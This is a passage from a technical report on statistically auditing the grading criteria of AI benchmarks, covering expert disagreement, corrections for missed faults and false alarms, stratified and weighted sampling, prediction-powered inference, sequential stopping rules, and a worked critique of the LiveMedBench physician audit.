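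Finally, the formulas count a criterion as sound whenever the expert finds nothing wrong with it, so if the expert misses faults, every upper bound in this section is too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on treatment harms, tells reviewers who find no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies when an expert finds no faults in a sample of criteria.

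## What if the auditors disagree or miss errors?

An auditor who misses a faulty criterion makes a collection look better than it is, and one who flags a sound criterion makes it look worse. An auditor's sensitivity is the probability of recognising the fault in a faulty criterion, and specificity is the probability of passing a sound one. If two experts disagree about a matter of fact, at least one is wrong, so published figures on expert agreement give a rough idea of how often auditors make mistakes.

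### How far experts agree

These figures are hard to compare because the experts judged different things. Several projects measured only whether experts agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote criteria for 80 tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. Two more experts in the same field then regraded a sample of 1,127 pairs, each made up of an answer and a criterion.

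| Source | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion | Macro-F1 of 0.681 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a legal or financial criterion | Kappa of 0.589, macro-F1 of 0.813 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion in finance or three other fields | Kappa of 0.912 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether a legal or financial criterion is well constructed, accurate and relevant | Reviewers accepted 93.9% |
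| Farrow and colleagues | Whether an inserted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment | Same verdict on 69.2% of errors |
| Lee and colleagues | Which of two rubrics they would rather use for grading | Kappa of 0.03, AC1 of 0.60 |

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, who said "met" 77% of the time and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For two physicians with these rates, when one says "met", the other agrees about 85% of the time, but when one says "not met", the other agrees only about 51% of the time. Macro-F1 measures agreement on yes-or-no verdicts and counts "met" and "not met" equally, even if one is much rarer. Here it is the average of the two agreement rates, or 0.68.

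In the sample of 3,000 verdicts behind the 0.681 figure, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians. The model therefore agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other.

A developer probably can't resolve disagreement by replacing a few unusually strict or lenient auditors. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When they removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

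The much higher agreement in *ProfBench* may reflect more explicit criteria. One criterion is whether an answer states that a breach of a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, and a grader can check this by looking for the statement. The experts had also revised their criteria. Reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage, although the figure doesn't separate false criteria from badly worded ones. The kappa of 0.912 covers all four fields, so agreement in finance alone could be higher or lower.

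Only the 93.9% figure concerns whether the criteria themselves are sound. Legal and financial experts who had not written the tasks rejected the other 6.1%, which would be about 1,180 of PRBench's 19,356 criteria. They may have wrongly rejected some of these, and anchoring may have led them to accept some faulty criteria.

### Why kappa can be near zero when experts mostly agree

Each pair of Lee and colleagues' three analysts gave the same verdict on an average of 66.7% of the 45 questions (90 of 135 pairwise comparisons). But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, is only 0.03. Kilem Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, is 0.60.

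Fleiss' kappa and AC1 both correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but they estimate it differently. Fleiss' kappa uses the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all the verdicts would match. Because 79% of verdicts favoured the generated rubric, 16% the expert rubric and 5% neither, that probability is 65.5%. AC1 assumes that graders guess only in some cases. Its estimate adds up p × (1 − p) for the three possible verdicts, where p is each verdict's share, and divides the total by two, the number of possible verdicts minus one. The result is 17.2%.

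| | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Estimated chance agreement | 65.5% | 17.2% |
| Result | 0.03 | 0.60 |

All three analysts usually preferred the generated rubric, which the AC1 reflects. The kappa is low because they rarely agreed on the exceptions. They were unanimous on 23 questions, always in favour of the generated rubric.

The same thing happened with the 12 clinical reviewers in Farrow and colleagues' study, who included doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers assessed each of 117 inserted errors and gave the same verdict on 81 (69%). But reviewers judged that the error would change the patient's care in 80.3% of verdicts, so chance alone would produce about 68% agreement. The kappa is therefore about 0.03. Most disagreements concerned four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, additional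 diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. Without these, agreement rises to 84%. An invented study can mislead a patient without changing the treatment, so some of the disagreement probably came from the question the reviewers had to answer.

Rubric audits are prone to the same problem because most criteria are sound. Suppose two auditors each flag 4 of the same 100 criteria, but only one criterion is on both lists. They agree on 94 of the 100, with a kappa of 0.22 and an AC1 of 0.94. None of these numbers makes it obvious that each auditor passed three of the four criteria the other flagged. A developer should therefore publish the counts: one criterion flagged by both, three by each auditor alone and 93 by neither.

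### Errors in expert rubrics

An auditor can't treat an expert rubric as an answer key, as the three errors in the expert rubrics that Lee and colleagues' analysts reviewed show:

- **Shake Shack:** The rubric includes changes in head-office costs and the cost of opening new restaurants in restaurant-level profit, a measure that excludes both.
- **Intel:** The rubric says that revenue fell in 2024 in two divisions, one for data centres and AI and the other for networking. Revenue grew in both.
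- **Tesla:** The rubric's figure for car sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 does not fit its other figures for that quarter. One analyst identified it as the third-quarter figure.

The researchers had confirmed the Shake Shack and Intel errors against the companies' annual reports before the review, and learned of the Tesla error from the analysts. They did not investigate the other figures that analysts questioned, so there may be more errors.

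Errors like these distort comparisons between expert and generated rubrics. A generated criterion that correctly states that Intel's revenue grew would not match the expert's incorrect one, which would lower the generated rubric's coverage.

In the review, two analysts pointed out both of the errors that the researchers already knew about, and the third mentioned neither. The third was the only one who never used the coding assistant provided for checking figures against public sources. This fits the idea that looking up figures helps auditors find errors, but there were only two known errors, and the analysts were asked to choose between rubrics, not to list every mistake.

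### Correcting for missed faults

If a share p of the criteria is faulty and an auditor's sensitivity is s, the auditor will flag a fault in a random criterion with probability p × s. For a sample of n criteria:

chance of finding no faults = (1 − p × s)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of criteria are faulty and the auditor recognises 60% of faults. The chance of finding a fault in any one criterion is then 0.6%. The auditor has to check 498 criteria to bring the chance of finding no faults below 5%, compared with 299 if they recognised every fault.

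| Auditor sensitivity | Clean checks needed for an upper bound of 1% | Upper bound after 299 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 373 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 498 | 1.7% |
| 40% | 748 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 1,497 | 5.0% |

When auditors find no errors in a sample, the developer can correct the upper bound on the error rate by dividing it by the auditors' sensitivity, the share of real errors they catch. For example, if the bound is 1% and the sensitivity is 0.6, the corrected bound is about 1.7%.

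Having two auditors check every criterion also lowers the bound, but it takes more readings than having one auditor check a larger sample. If each recognises 60% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they recognise 84% (1 − 0.4²). They would each need to check 356 criteria, or 712 readings in total, to reach the same bound as one auditor checking 498. However, two auditors find more of the faults in the sample, and comparing their results helps to estimate their sensitivity.

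### Correcting for false alarms

When an audit flags some criteria, the developer also has to allow for false alarms. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same formula works for faulty criteria:

true error rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% flags 4% of criteria. The estimated share of criteria that are faulty is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1), or about 2.9%. In a sample of 1,000 criteria, about 29 would be faulty. The auditor would find 21 of these, miss 9 (the numbers are rounded) and wrongly flag 19 sound criteria, so almost half of the 40 flags would be false alarms.

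If the specificity is 95%, the formula gives an impossible −1.5%. An auditor who wrongly flags 5% of sound criteria would flag about 50 in 1,000 even if all 1,000 were sound, so all 40 flags could be false alarms. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the estimate is 4% ÷ 0.7, or 5.7%.

A small difference in specificity therefore matters a great deal but is hard to measure. If an auditor wrongly flags 2 of 100 criteria known to be sound, the best estimate of specificity is 98%, but the 95% interval, from about 93% to nearly 100%, is too wide to distinguish the two cases above.

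The correction also makes the estimate less precise. If the auditor flags 20 of 500 criteria, the 95% interval for the observed rate is about 2.5% to 6.1%. Correcting for a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% widens it to about 0.7% to 6%. Uncertainty about the sensitivity and specificity would widen it further.

*Does the Citation Matter?* similarly corrects for the mistakes of a program, which judged whether the web pages Google cited supported Google's medical statements. The program disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of these it rejected a statement that people considered supported. Because the errors were so one-sided, checking more statements would not have made them cancel out. After correction, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they were cited for.

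In a rubric audit, it is often simpler to have a second expert check every flagged criterion against its source and remove the false alarms. In the example with 1,000 criteria, the second expert would recheck 40 and confirm about 21 faults. The developer can then divide the confirmed rate of 2.1% by the sensitivity of 70%, which gives roughly the same 2.9% without an estimate of specificity.

### Measuring an auditor's sensitivity

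The most direct method is to plant known faults. The developer takes criteria that experts have carefully confirmed, introduces one error into each and mixes them with the real sample. For example, the developer might change 4 g to 6 g, or replace a Scottish time limit with the English one. The auditors know the sample may contain planted faults, but not which criteria have them. The developer has to remove the altered criteria afterwards so that nobody uses them to grade answers.

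An audit could adapt Farrow and colleagues' method of inserting errors into medical answers, but experts would also need to confirm that each inserted error is really a fault.

If an auditor finds 30 of 50 planted faults, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. A cautious developer would plan for 45%, which raises the number of clean checks needed for a 1% bound from 498 to 665. The estimate will be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. Sensitivity can also vary by type of fault. For example, an auditor might notice nearly every reversed penalty but only half of the wrong doses.

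Two auditors who check the same criteria independently can provide an estimate of each other's sensitivity from real faults. For example, after false alarms are removed, Auditor A might have found 20 faults and Auditor B 15, including 10 that both found. A found 10 of B's 15, which suggests a sensitivity of 67%, and B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests 50%. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30 faults. Together they found 25, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

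The estimate depends heavily on how many faults both auditors find. Two physicians audited the same 292 criteria in LiveMedBench, and one rejected 12 while the other rejected 26. If all the rejections were justified, the estimated total would be 31 faults if both physicians had rejected 10 of the same criteria, and 78 if they had rejected only four of the same ones.

When auditors disagree, a third expert can decide after examining the source and the auditors' reasons. That expert should also check some criteria that both auditors passed, since those never come up for dispute. Showing auditors some criteria a second time without telling them can also help check their consistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at the same breast biopsies repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time in cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

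None of these methods can reveal a fault that every available expert would miss. Suppose there are 40 faults in the double-review example instead of 30, and the extra 10 come from an outdated guideline that both auditors learned. The auditors would find the same faults as before and still estimate that five remain, when the true number is 15. Planting faults doesn't help, because whoever plants them has to know that they are wrong. An adjudicator with the same training may also approve the same mistake. Auditors with different training might catch some of these faults, and so might a search for recent changes in the law or in medical guidelines. But even a corrected upper bound covers only the kinds of fault that the experts can recognise.

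### When professionals legitimately disagree

Sometimes two auditors disagree and neither is wrong. Before concluding this, the developer should check whether the question is missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 HealthBench cases that physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty in the question | Share of cases in which physicians disagreed |
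|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| None | 13.2% |

Missing information was associated with far more disagreement among the physicians, while genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference. The physicians were judging whether answers met criteria, so this result doesn't show that they would agree on the right treatment in uncertain cases. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would help, but most of the disagreement would probably remain.

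If the disagreement is legitimate, no single criterion is right, and the developer has three main options.

**A criterion can accept more than one answer.** Suppose a company earns $12 million in a year when its shareholders' equity rises from $80 million to $120 million. Its return on equity is 10% if an analyst divides by year-end equity and 12% if the analyst divides by the average. The criterion can accept either figure if the answer uses the matching method. Lee and colleagues' FinAutoRubric gives each well-supported method its own accepted value and doesn't allow an answer to mix methods. The same approach works in law when US appeals courts interpret a statute differently and the question doesn't say where the case arose.

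**Dropping the criterion** makes sense for a minor point on which professionals' preferences differ. It is risky on an important subject, because the rubric would then not penalize even an indefensible answer. If doctors disagree about which of two drugs to try first, the developer can remove the criterion that requires one of them but keep a penalty for recommending a drug that would be dangerous for the patient.

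**Reporting scores under both sets of weights shows whether a disagreement affects the ranking.** Lee and colleagues' analysts disagreed about how many points a rubric should give for intermediate steps. One objected to generated rubrics that gave too many, and another wanted credit for each step so that a single mistake would not lose the credit for the rest of an answer. An answer that gets every step right but the final calculation wrong scores 20% if the steps are worth 20 points out of 100 and 60% if they are worth 60. A bank choosing between two AI systems can ignore the disagreement if the same system scores higher under both sets of weights. If the ranking changes, the bank has to decide which weights suit its work.

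Borgohain and Mariathas similarly recommend keeping the full range of physicians' verdicts, so that users can distinguish an answer that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority. That requires more than two experts per case. In the HealthBench data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two, so a disagreement was nearly always a tie.

A developer should also report disputed criteria separately from clear faults. If auditors check 500 criteria, agree that 12 are faulty and disagree about another 10, the observed error rate is 2.4% if the disputed criteria aren't counted as faulty and 4.4% if they are.

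## Should experts check at random or where errors are likeliest?

A developer may audit a collection of criteria to estimate how many are faulty or to remove the faulty ones. A random sample suits estimation because it resembles the whole collection. To remove errors, experts should look where faults are most common or most dangerous, but what they find there is of little use for estimating how many faults the rest contains.

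In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 criteria, 1,000 state a dose, a statute or a financial figure. If 10% of these risky criteria are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 9,000, the collection contains 190 faults (100 + 90), an error rate of 1.9%. Experts who recognise every fault would find about 10 by checking 500 criteria at random, leaving 180. They would find 100 by checking all 1,000 risky criteria, which is twice as much work.

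The other 90 faults remain undetected, so the experts should also check a random sample of the other 9,000 criteria. If they found no faults in a sample of 299, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1% on that group's error rate.

If the group's error rate really is 1%, however, a sample of 299 will be clean only about 5% of the time. The experts will find three faults on average, and between one and six in more than 90% of samples. Three faults would give an upper bound of about 2.6% on the error rate. Even if the experts made 1,000 checks and found the expected ten faults, the bound would be 1.7%. A clean sample becomes likely only if the true error rate is much lower than the developer needs to show. At a rate of 0.1%, it would happen 74% of the time.

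### Combining the results

The experts have now made 1,299 checks and found about 103 faults, or 7.9%. Reporting this as the collection's error rate would overstate it by a factor of four, because most of the checks were in the risky group. Dividing the 100 faults in that group by all 10,000 criteria would understate the rate, at 1%, because it assumes the criteria outside the group have no faults. In *NPCBench*, targeted and broader audits gave different rates of agreement with physicians, so the choice of cases matters in practice too.

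The correct method is to multiply each group's error rate by its share of the collection and add the results:

overall error rate = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

The upper bound is calculated the same way. The experts checked every risky criterion, so the 10% is exact, and the bound for the whole collection is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2.6%, or about 3.3%. The bound falls to about 2.3% after the developer corrects the 103 faults.

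### Dividing a fixed number of checks

Statisticians call this method stratified sampling and the groups strata. It also helps when experts can't check every risky criterion. The table shows some ways to divide 500 checks. A smaller standard error means a more precise estimate.

| Risky criteria checked | Other criteria checked | Faults found on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
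| Left to chance | Left to chance | 9.5 | 0.60 points |
| 50 | 450 | 9.5 | 0.58 points |
| 125 | 375 | 16 | 0.52 points |
| 250 | 250 | 28 | 0.58 points |
| 500 | 0 | 50 | No estimate possible |

The third row gives the most precise estimate and follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Under this rule, the number of checks in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For a group with error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which is 0.3 for the risky criteria and about 0.1 for the others.

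An even split is nearly as precise as a simple random sample and finds three times as many faults. It is a good choice for a developer who wants both an estimate and a cleaner collection. Only the method in the last row provides no estimate.

Neyman's rule can give a less precise estimate than a simple random sample if the developer guesses the error rates badly. Suppose the developer believes that only 0.01% of the other 9,000 criteria are faulty. The rule would then assign them just 115 of the 500 checks, and the standard error would rise to 0.84 points.

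In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they used models' scores to decide which answers people should judge. Uneven sampling improved some estimates but made others worse when the model was confident about answers on which people's verdicts varied. They recommend starting with a simple method: group the items by the model's score, sample each group in proportion to its size, and combine the groups' average human scores.

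### Inverse-probability weighting

An audit can also give every criterion its own chance of selection. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer divides each fault by the probability that the audit would include that criterion:

estimated error rate = (sum of 1 ÷ probability of selection, over the faults found) ÷ number of criteria in the collection

In the third row of the table, each risky criterion has a 1 in 8 chance of being checked, and each of the others has a 1 in 24 chance. Each fault found in the first group therefore counts as 8 faults, and each fault found in the second counts as 24. If experts find 12 faults in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimate is 12 × 8 + 4 × 24, or 192 faults, which is 1.9% of the collection. Without this weighting, the rate would be 16 faults ÷ 500 criteria checked, or 3.2%.

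The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates would be right on average over many samples, though any single estimate can be too high or too low. It works only if the developer knows each criterion's probability of being picked and none of those probabilities is zero. A lawyer who picks out criteria that "look wrong" may find many faults, but nobody can say how likely the lawyer was to pick each one, so the method can't be applied.

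Very small selection probabilities also cause problems. If a criterion with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection is picked and found faulty, it alone adds 1,000 faults to the estimate. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) tested such designs on descriptions of grants to US universities. The confidence intervals contained the true total too rarely unless every description had some minimum chance of selection. A rubric developer could get the same protection by reserving part of the audit, perhaps a fifth, for a simple random sample.

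### Sampling in proportion to weight

Financial auditors commonly sample accounts in proportion to their reported dollar value, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). This makes larger accounts more likely to be checked, which is useful because an error in a $1 million account matters more than one in a $100 account. A rubric audit can similarly sample criteria in proportion to their points, ignoring the minus sign on penalties.

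Suppose each of the 1,000 risky criteria is worth 8 points and each of the others is worth 2, for a total of 26,000 points. If experts sampled 500 criteria in proportion to their points, they would check about 154 risky criteria and 346 others, and find about 19 faults. That means an estimated 3.8% of the points (19/500) depend on faulty criteria. This share is twice the error rate of 1.9% because the faults are concentrated in the criteria worth more points. It is more useful than the error rate for judging how far the scores could be wrong.

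Random selection is still essential. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* that an auditor who wants complete certainty should start with the largest transactions and stop when the unchecked ones add up to less than the permitted error. In this example, experts would have to check at least 9,350 criteria before the rest were worth no more than 5% of the points.

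A criterion that appears in many rubrics should be weighted by its total points across all of them, so a 5-point criterion in 40 rubrics counts for 200 points. Similarly, in Koomullil's data, the word "Education" described 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, so one wrong decision about that word would affect all of them.

Points are a poor guide to danger if the rubric's weights are miscalibrated. Experts could instead rate the severity of each type of criterion before they draw the sample, then use those ratings to set the chances of selection.

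The direction of an error also matters. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya that help determine conservation payments. When experts corrected the submitted species labels, the biodiversity score fell from 8.16 to 4.94. Confusing two common species may barely change such a score, but labelling cattle as lions adds a rare species that wasn't there. An error rate that counts every fault equally doesn't show this difference, whether the faults are in wildlife records or rubrics.

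### Prediction-powered inference

A model can examine all 10,000 criteria for a small fraction of what experts would cost, but some of its flags will be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of expert checks to correct the model's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general method for research with machine-learning predictions, building on a technique that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. For an audit, the formula is:

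estimated error rate = share of all criteria the model flags − (share of the sample the model flags − share of the sample experts find faulty)

Suppose the model flags 200 of the 10,000 criteria, or 2.0%. Experts check 500 at random without seeing the flags and find 12 faulty, or 2.4%. The model had flagged 13 of the same 500, or 2.6%. The estimated fault rate is 2.0% − (2.6% − 2.4%), or 1.8%. The method lowers the experts' 2.4% because the sample had a higher proportion of flagged criteria than the full set, and so probably a higher proportion of faults too.

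If 10 of the 13 flags were correct, the 95% interval is 0.9% to 2.7%, compared with 1.1% to 3.7% from the experts' verdicts alone. Both intervals use a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when faults are rare. The narrower one depends on only five disagreements between the model and the experts (three false alarms and two missed faults), so it is a rough guide rather than a guarantee.

### When the model saves expert time

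A poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The method saves expert time only if the differences between the model's verdicts and the experts' vary less than the experts' verdicts do. When faults are rare, this roughly means that the model must disagree with the experts on fewer criteria than the experts find faulty.

That condition is hard to meet. In this example, 1.9% of criteria are faulty. A model that recognises 80% of faults but wrongly flags 5% of sound criteria would disagree with the experts on 5.3% of the collection. The basic formula would then require 2.7 times as many expert checks as it would without the model.

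A later version avoids this problem by adjusting how much the model counts:

estimated error rate = share of the sample experts find faulty + λ × (share of all criteria the model flags − share of the sample the model flags)

Setting λ (lambda) to 0 leaves out the model's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that, with the best λ and a large collection, the number of expert checks needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the model's and the experts' verdicts. The table applies their formulas to the example.

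| Model | Squared correlation | Expert checks needed, basic method | Expert checks needed, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of faults, wrongly flags 5% of sound criteria | 0.17 | 2.7 times as many | 17% fewer |
| Finds 80% of faults, wrongly flags 0.5% of sound criteria | 0.60 | 53% fewer | 60% fewer |

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a model below 0.2 too poor to use. By that standard, only the second model is good enough.

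The first model can still help experts choose which criteria to check. About 24% of the criteria it flags are faulty, compared with 0.4% of the rest. Under Neyman's rule, experts with 500 checks would spend about 157 on flagged criteria and 343 on the others. They would find about 38 faults, compared with 10 if they checked at random, and their estimate would be as precise as one from more than 1,200 random checks. To plan this, the developer would need reasonable estimates of both error rates. The example suggests that a mediocre model is more useful for choosing the sample than for correcting the average.

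Correcting an estimate with the model's verdicts may help little if the sample already uses them. Liu and colleagues found that after they sorted answers into ten groups by score, the best correction of this kind reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5.3%. In Koomullil's study, predictions reduced the variance by a factor of seven with a simple random sample, but narrowed the interval by only 3% when the sample was already stratified by the models' votes.

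### Corrections for model graders

Researchers have applied these methods mostly to models that grade answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that use prediction-powered inference to evaluate AI systems. None of the studies described here used it to audit rubric criteria. The same arithmetic would apply, but faulty criteria are probably much rarer than wrong answers, so the savings could be smaller.

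Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses estimates of a grader's sensitivity and specificity. Both methods need human verdicts on some of the answers. *Med-HEAL* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction with 100 human-verified examples to adjust GPT-4o's verdicts on answers about hospital discharge summaries.

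Agreement between models and people is often too low to save much human labeling. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same chatbot answer as people did in 68.3% of comparisons. If the model and the people each picked either answer half the time, the squared correlation between their choices would be only about 0.13. The researchers therefore looked for a subset of comparisons where the model was more likely to agree with people.

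### Stopping when the results look good

A developer may want to stop an audit as soon as the result is good enough. Suppose the goal is to show that fewer than 5% of criteria are faulty. If experts find no faults in the first 59 criteria, the developer stops and reports success. If they find one, the developer continues to 93 checks, where a total of one fault still supports the claim. The next chances to stop are at 124 checks with two faults, 153 with three and 181 with four.

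Each of these results would justify the claim if the developer had chosen that sample size in advance. But if the true error rate is 5%, each look is another chance for a lucky result. The chance of a false claim rises from just under 5% at the first look to about 12% over all five, even though the developer would still report 95% confidence.

Anytime-valid tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false claim over the whole audit, however often the developer checks the results. Shekhar and colleagues explain them through betting. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that 5% of criteria are faulty. One possible bet multiplies the money by about 1.042 (0.99 ÷ 0.95) for each sound criterion and by 0.2 (0.01 ÷ 0.05) for each faulty one.

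If 5% of criteria are faulty, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, implies that a player has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the error rate is above 5%, the chance is lower. The developer can therefore check the total after every criterion and stop as soon as it reaches $20.

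| Faults found | Checks needed with one planned look | Checks needed with this bet and unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

Being able to stop at any time requires 14 more checks if the sample is clean and 20 more if it contains one fault. The developer can get upper and lower limits on the error rate, instead of testing one rate, by running bets against every possible rate and ruling out those against which the bets win enough. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that stays valid as the audit continues.

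The same precaution applies if experts change what they check after seeing early results. Liu and colleagues used a first round of human verdicts to plan a second, then pooled both rounds. Ordinary 95% intervals from the pooled data contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Confidence sequences can allow for such changes if the developer sets the selection probabilities before each check. Lin and colleagues used this approach to direct experts toward uncertain groups of wildlife labels. They needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate among 33,403 labels to within 2 percentage points, while an earlier anytime-valid method needed 4,021. The new method also used predictions and different statistics, so better targeting doesn't explain the whole reduction in checks.

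Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, found a smaller saving. Their method needed about 870 human verdicts to estimate human preferences between chatbot answers as precisely as the best alternative did with about 1,100. That alternative also chose its sample selectively, so the saving is relative to an already efficient method.

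### When an audit result expires

A sample of an old writer model's rubrics can't establish the error rate of a new writer's. Running the same screening model on the new rubrics may not reveal the difference, because it may miss more of the new writer's errors. Suppose the screening model detects 80% of the old writer's faulty criteria and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound ones. It flags 2.0% of the old collection, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true error rate of 1.9%. Now suppose the new writer has an error rate of 4% but makes many of the same mistakes as the screening model, which detects only 30% of its faulty criteria. If the screening model still wrongly flags 0.5% of sound criteria, it flags 1.7% of the new collection. Using the old sensitivity of 80%, the correction gives an error rate of 1.5%. The developer would conclude that the new writer was better, although it made twice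 as many errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal with model graders. The study measured each grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. A developer who changes the writer model should therefore have experts check a new random sample, even if the screening model stays the same.

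A new guideline can make existing criteria wrong. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 criteria give a starting age for mammograms, and the recommended age changes. If all 40 become wrong, the error rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. A random sample of 299 would include only about one of them, so experts should find and check every criterion on the subject. They can treat these as a separate stratum and keep the old result for the other 9,960 criteria if the new guideline doesn't affect those.

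If only the screening model changes, the experts' verdicts remain valid. The developer can run the new model on the whole collection, including the criteria the experts checked, and recalculate the correction. But Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method requires the model to be independent of the sample. If the developer used the experts' verdicts to improve the new model's instructions, the model will probably look more accurate on those criteria than on the rest, and the experts will need to check a fresh sample for the correction.

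## What do sampled audits amount to in medicine, law and finance?

Radiologists, lawyers and accountants already check samples of professional work, and their experience shows what can go wrong when people apply the sampling formulas. The three fields also differ in the faults their rubrics tend to contain and in how much harm one undetected fault can do.

### Medical faults that are too dangerous to leave to a sample

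The most dangerous errors in a medical rubric are often single numbers, such as a dose, a blood pressure threshold or the age at which screening should start. Even a very low error rate can be unacceptable for these. A small model wrote LiveMedBench's 16,702 criteria from physicians' online advice. If only 0.1% of them were false, there would be about 17 false criteria, any of which could reward an answer that recommends a fatal dose.

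An audit needs a very large sample to show that only a few criteria are faulty. If experts checked 299 of LiveMedBench's criteria at random and found no faults, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% were faulty, which still allows about 167 faulty criteria. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten were faulty, they would have to check about 4,300 and find no faults. At two minutes each, that would take more than 140 hours.

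A random sample with no faulty criteria gives even weaker assurance about the safety criteria, which matter most. Yan and colleagues label 6.9% of the criteria, or about 1,150, as concerning safety, which includes contraindications and warnings. A random sample of 299 would contain only about 21 of them. If all 21 were sound, up to 13% of the safety criteria (about 150) could still be faulty. Checking all 1,150 would take about 38 hours, which is a better use of expert time than a larger random sample. Experts would also need to search the other criteria for doses, because a criterion with a wrong dose could be labeled "accuracy" instead of safety.

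In the actual audit of LiveMedBench, one physician rejected 12 of the 292 criteria and the other rejected 26. Yan and colleagues report an agreement of 0.89 between the two (Gwet's AC1) and take it as a sign that the criteria are clinically precise. But together with the rejection counts, that figure implies that the physicians disagreed about roughly 28 criteria. They can therefore have both rejected only about five (12 + 26 − 2 × 5 = 28), and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.22.

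The estimated number of faults depends heavily on whose rejections count.

| Criteria counted as faulty | In the sample of 292 | Implied number in all 16,702 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by both physicians | About 5 (1.7%) | About 290 |
| Rejected by the first | 12 (4.1%) | About 690 |
| Rejected by the second | 26 (8.9%) | About 1,490 |
| Rejected by either | About 33 (11.3%) | About 1,890 |

Even the figure in the last row could be too low. If every rejection was justified and each physician missed faults independently of the other, the double-review formula gives 12 × 26 ÷ 5, or about 62 faults in the sample (21%). That is probably too high, because the physicians could also reject a criterion as irrelevant, and relevance is partly a matter of opinion. A third physician could narrow the range considerably by checking the 33 rejected criteria against sources, which might take an afternoon.

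LiveMedBench's method of producing criteria allows several kinds of error. Before the writer model starts, another model compares the physician's advice with medical guidelines and research. It discards the case if any of the advice contradicts them, but can keep advice that they don't mention. The writer model then turns each fact into criteria that reward stating it and penalize contradicting it. A penalty has to describe a plausible mistake, which the physician may never have mentioned, so the earlier check doesn't cover it. The benchmark also accepts posts from as early as January 2023, and the standard US advice on mammograms from that month was out of date by the middle of 2024.

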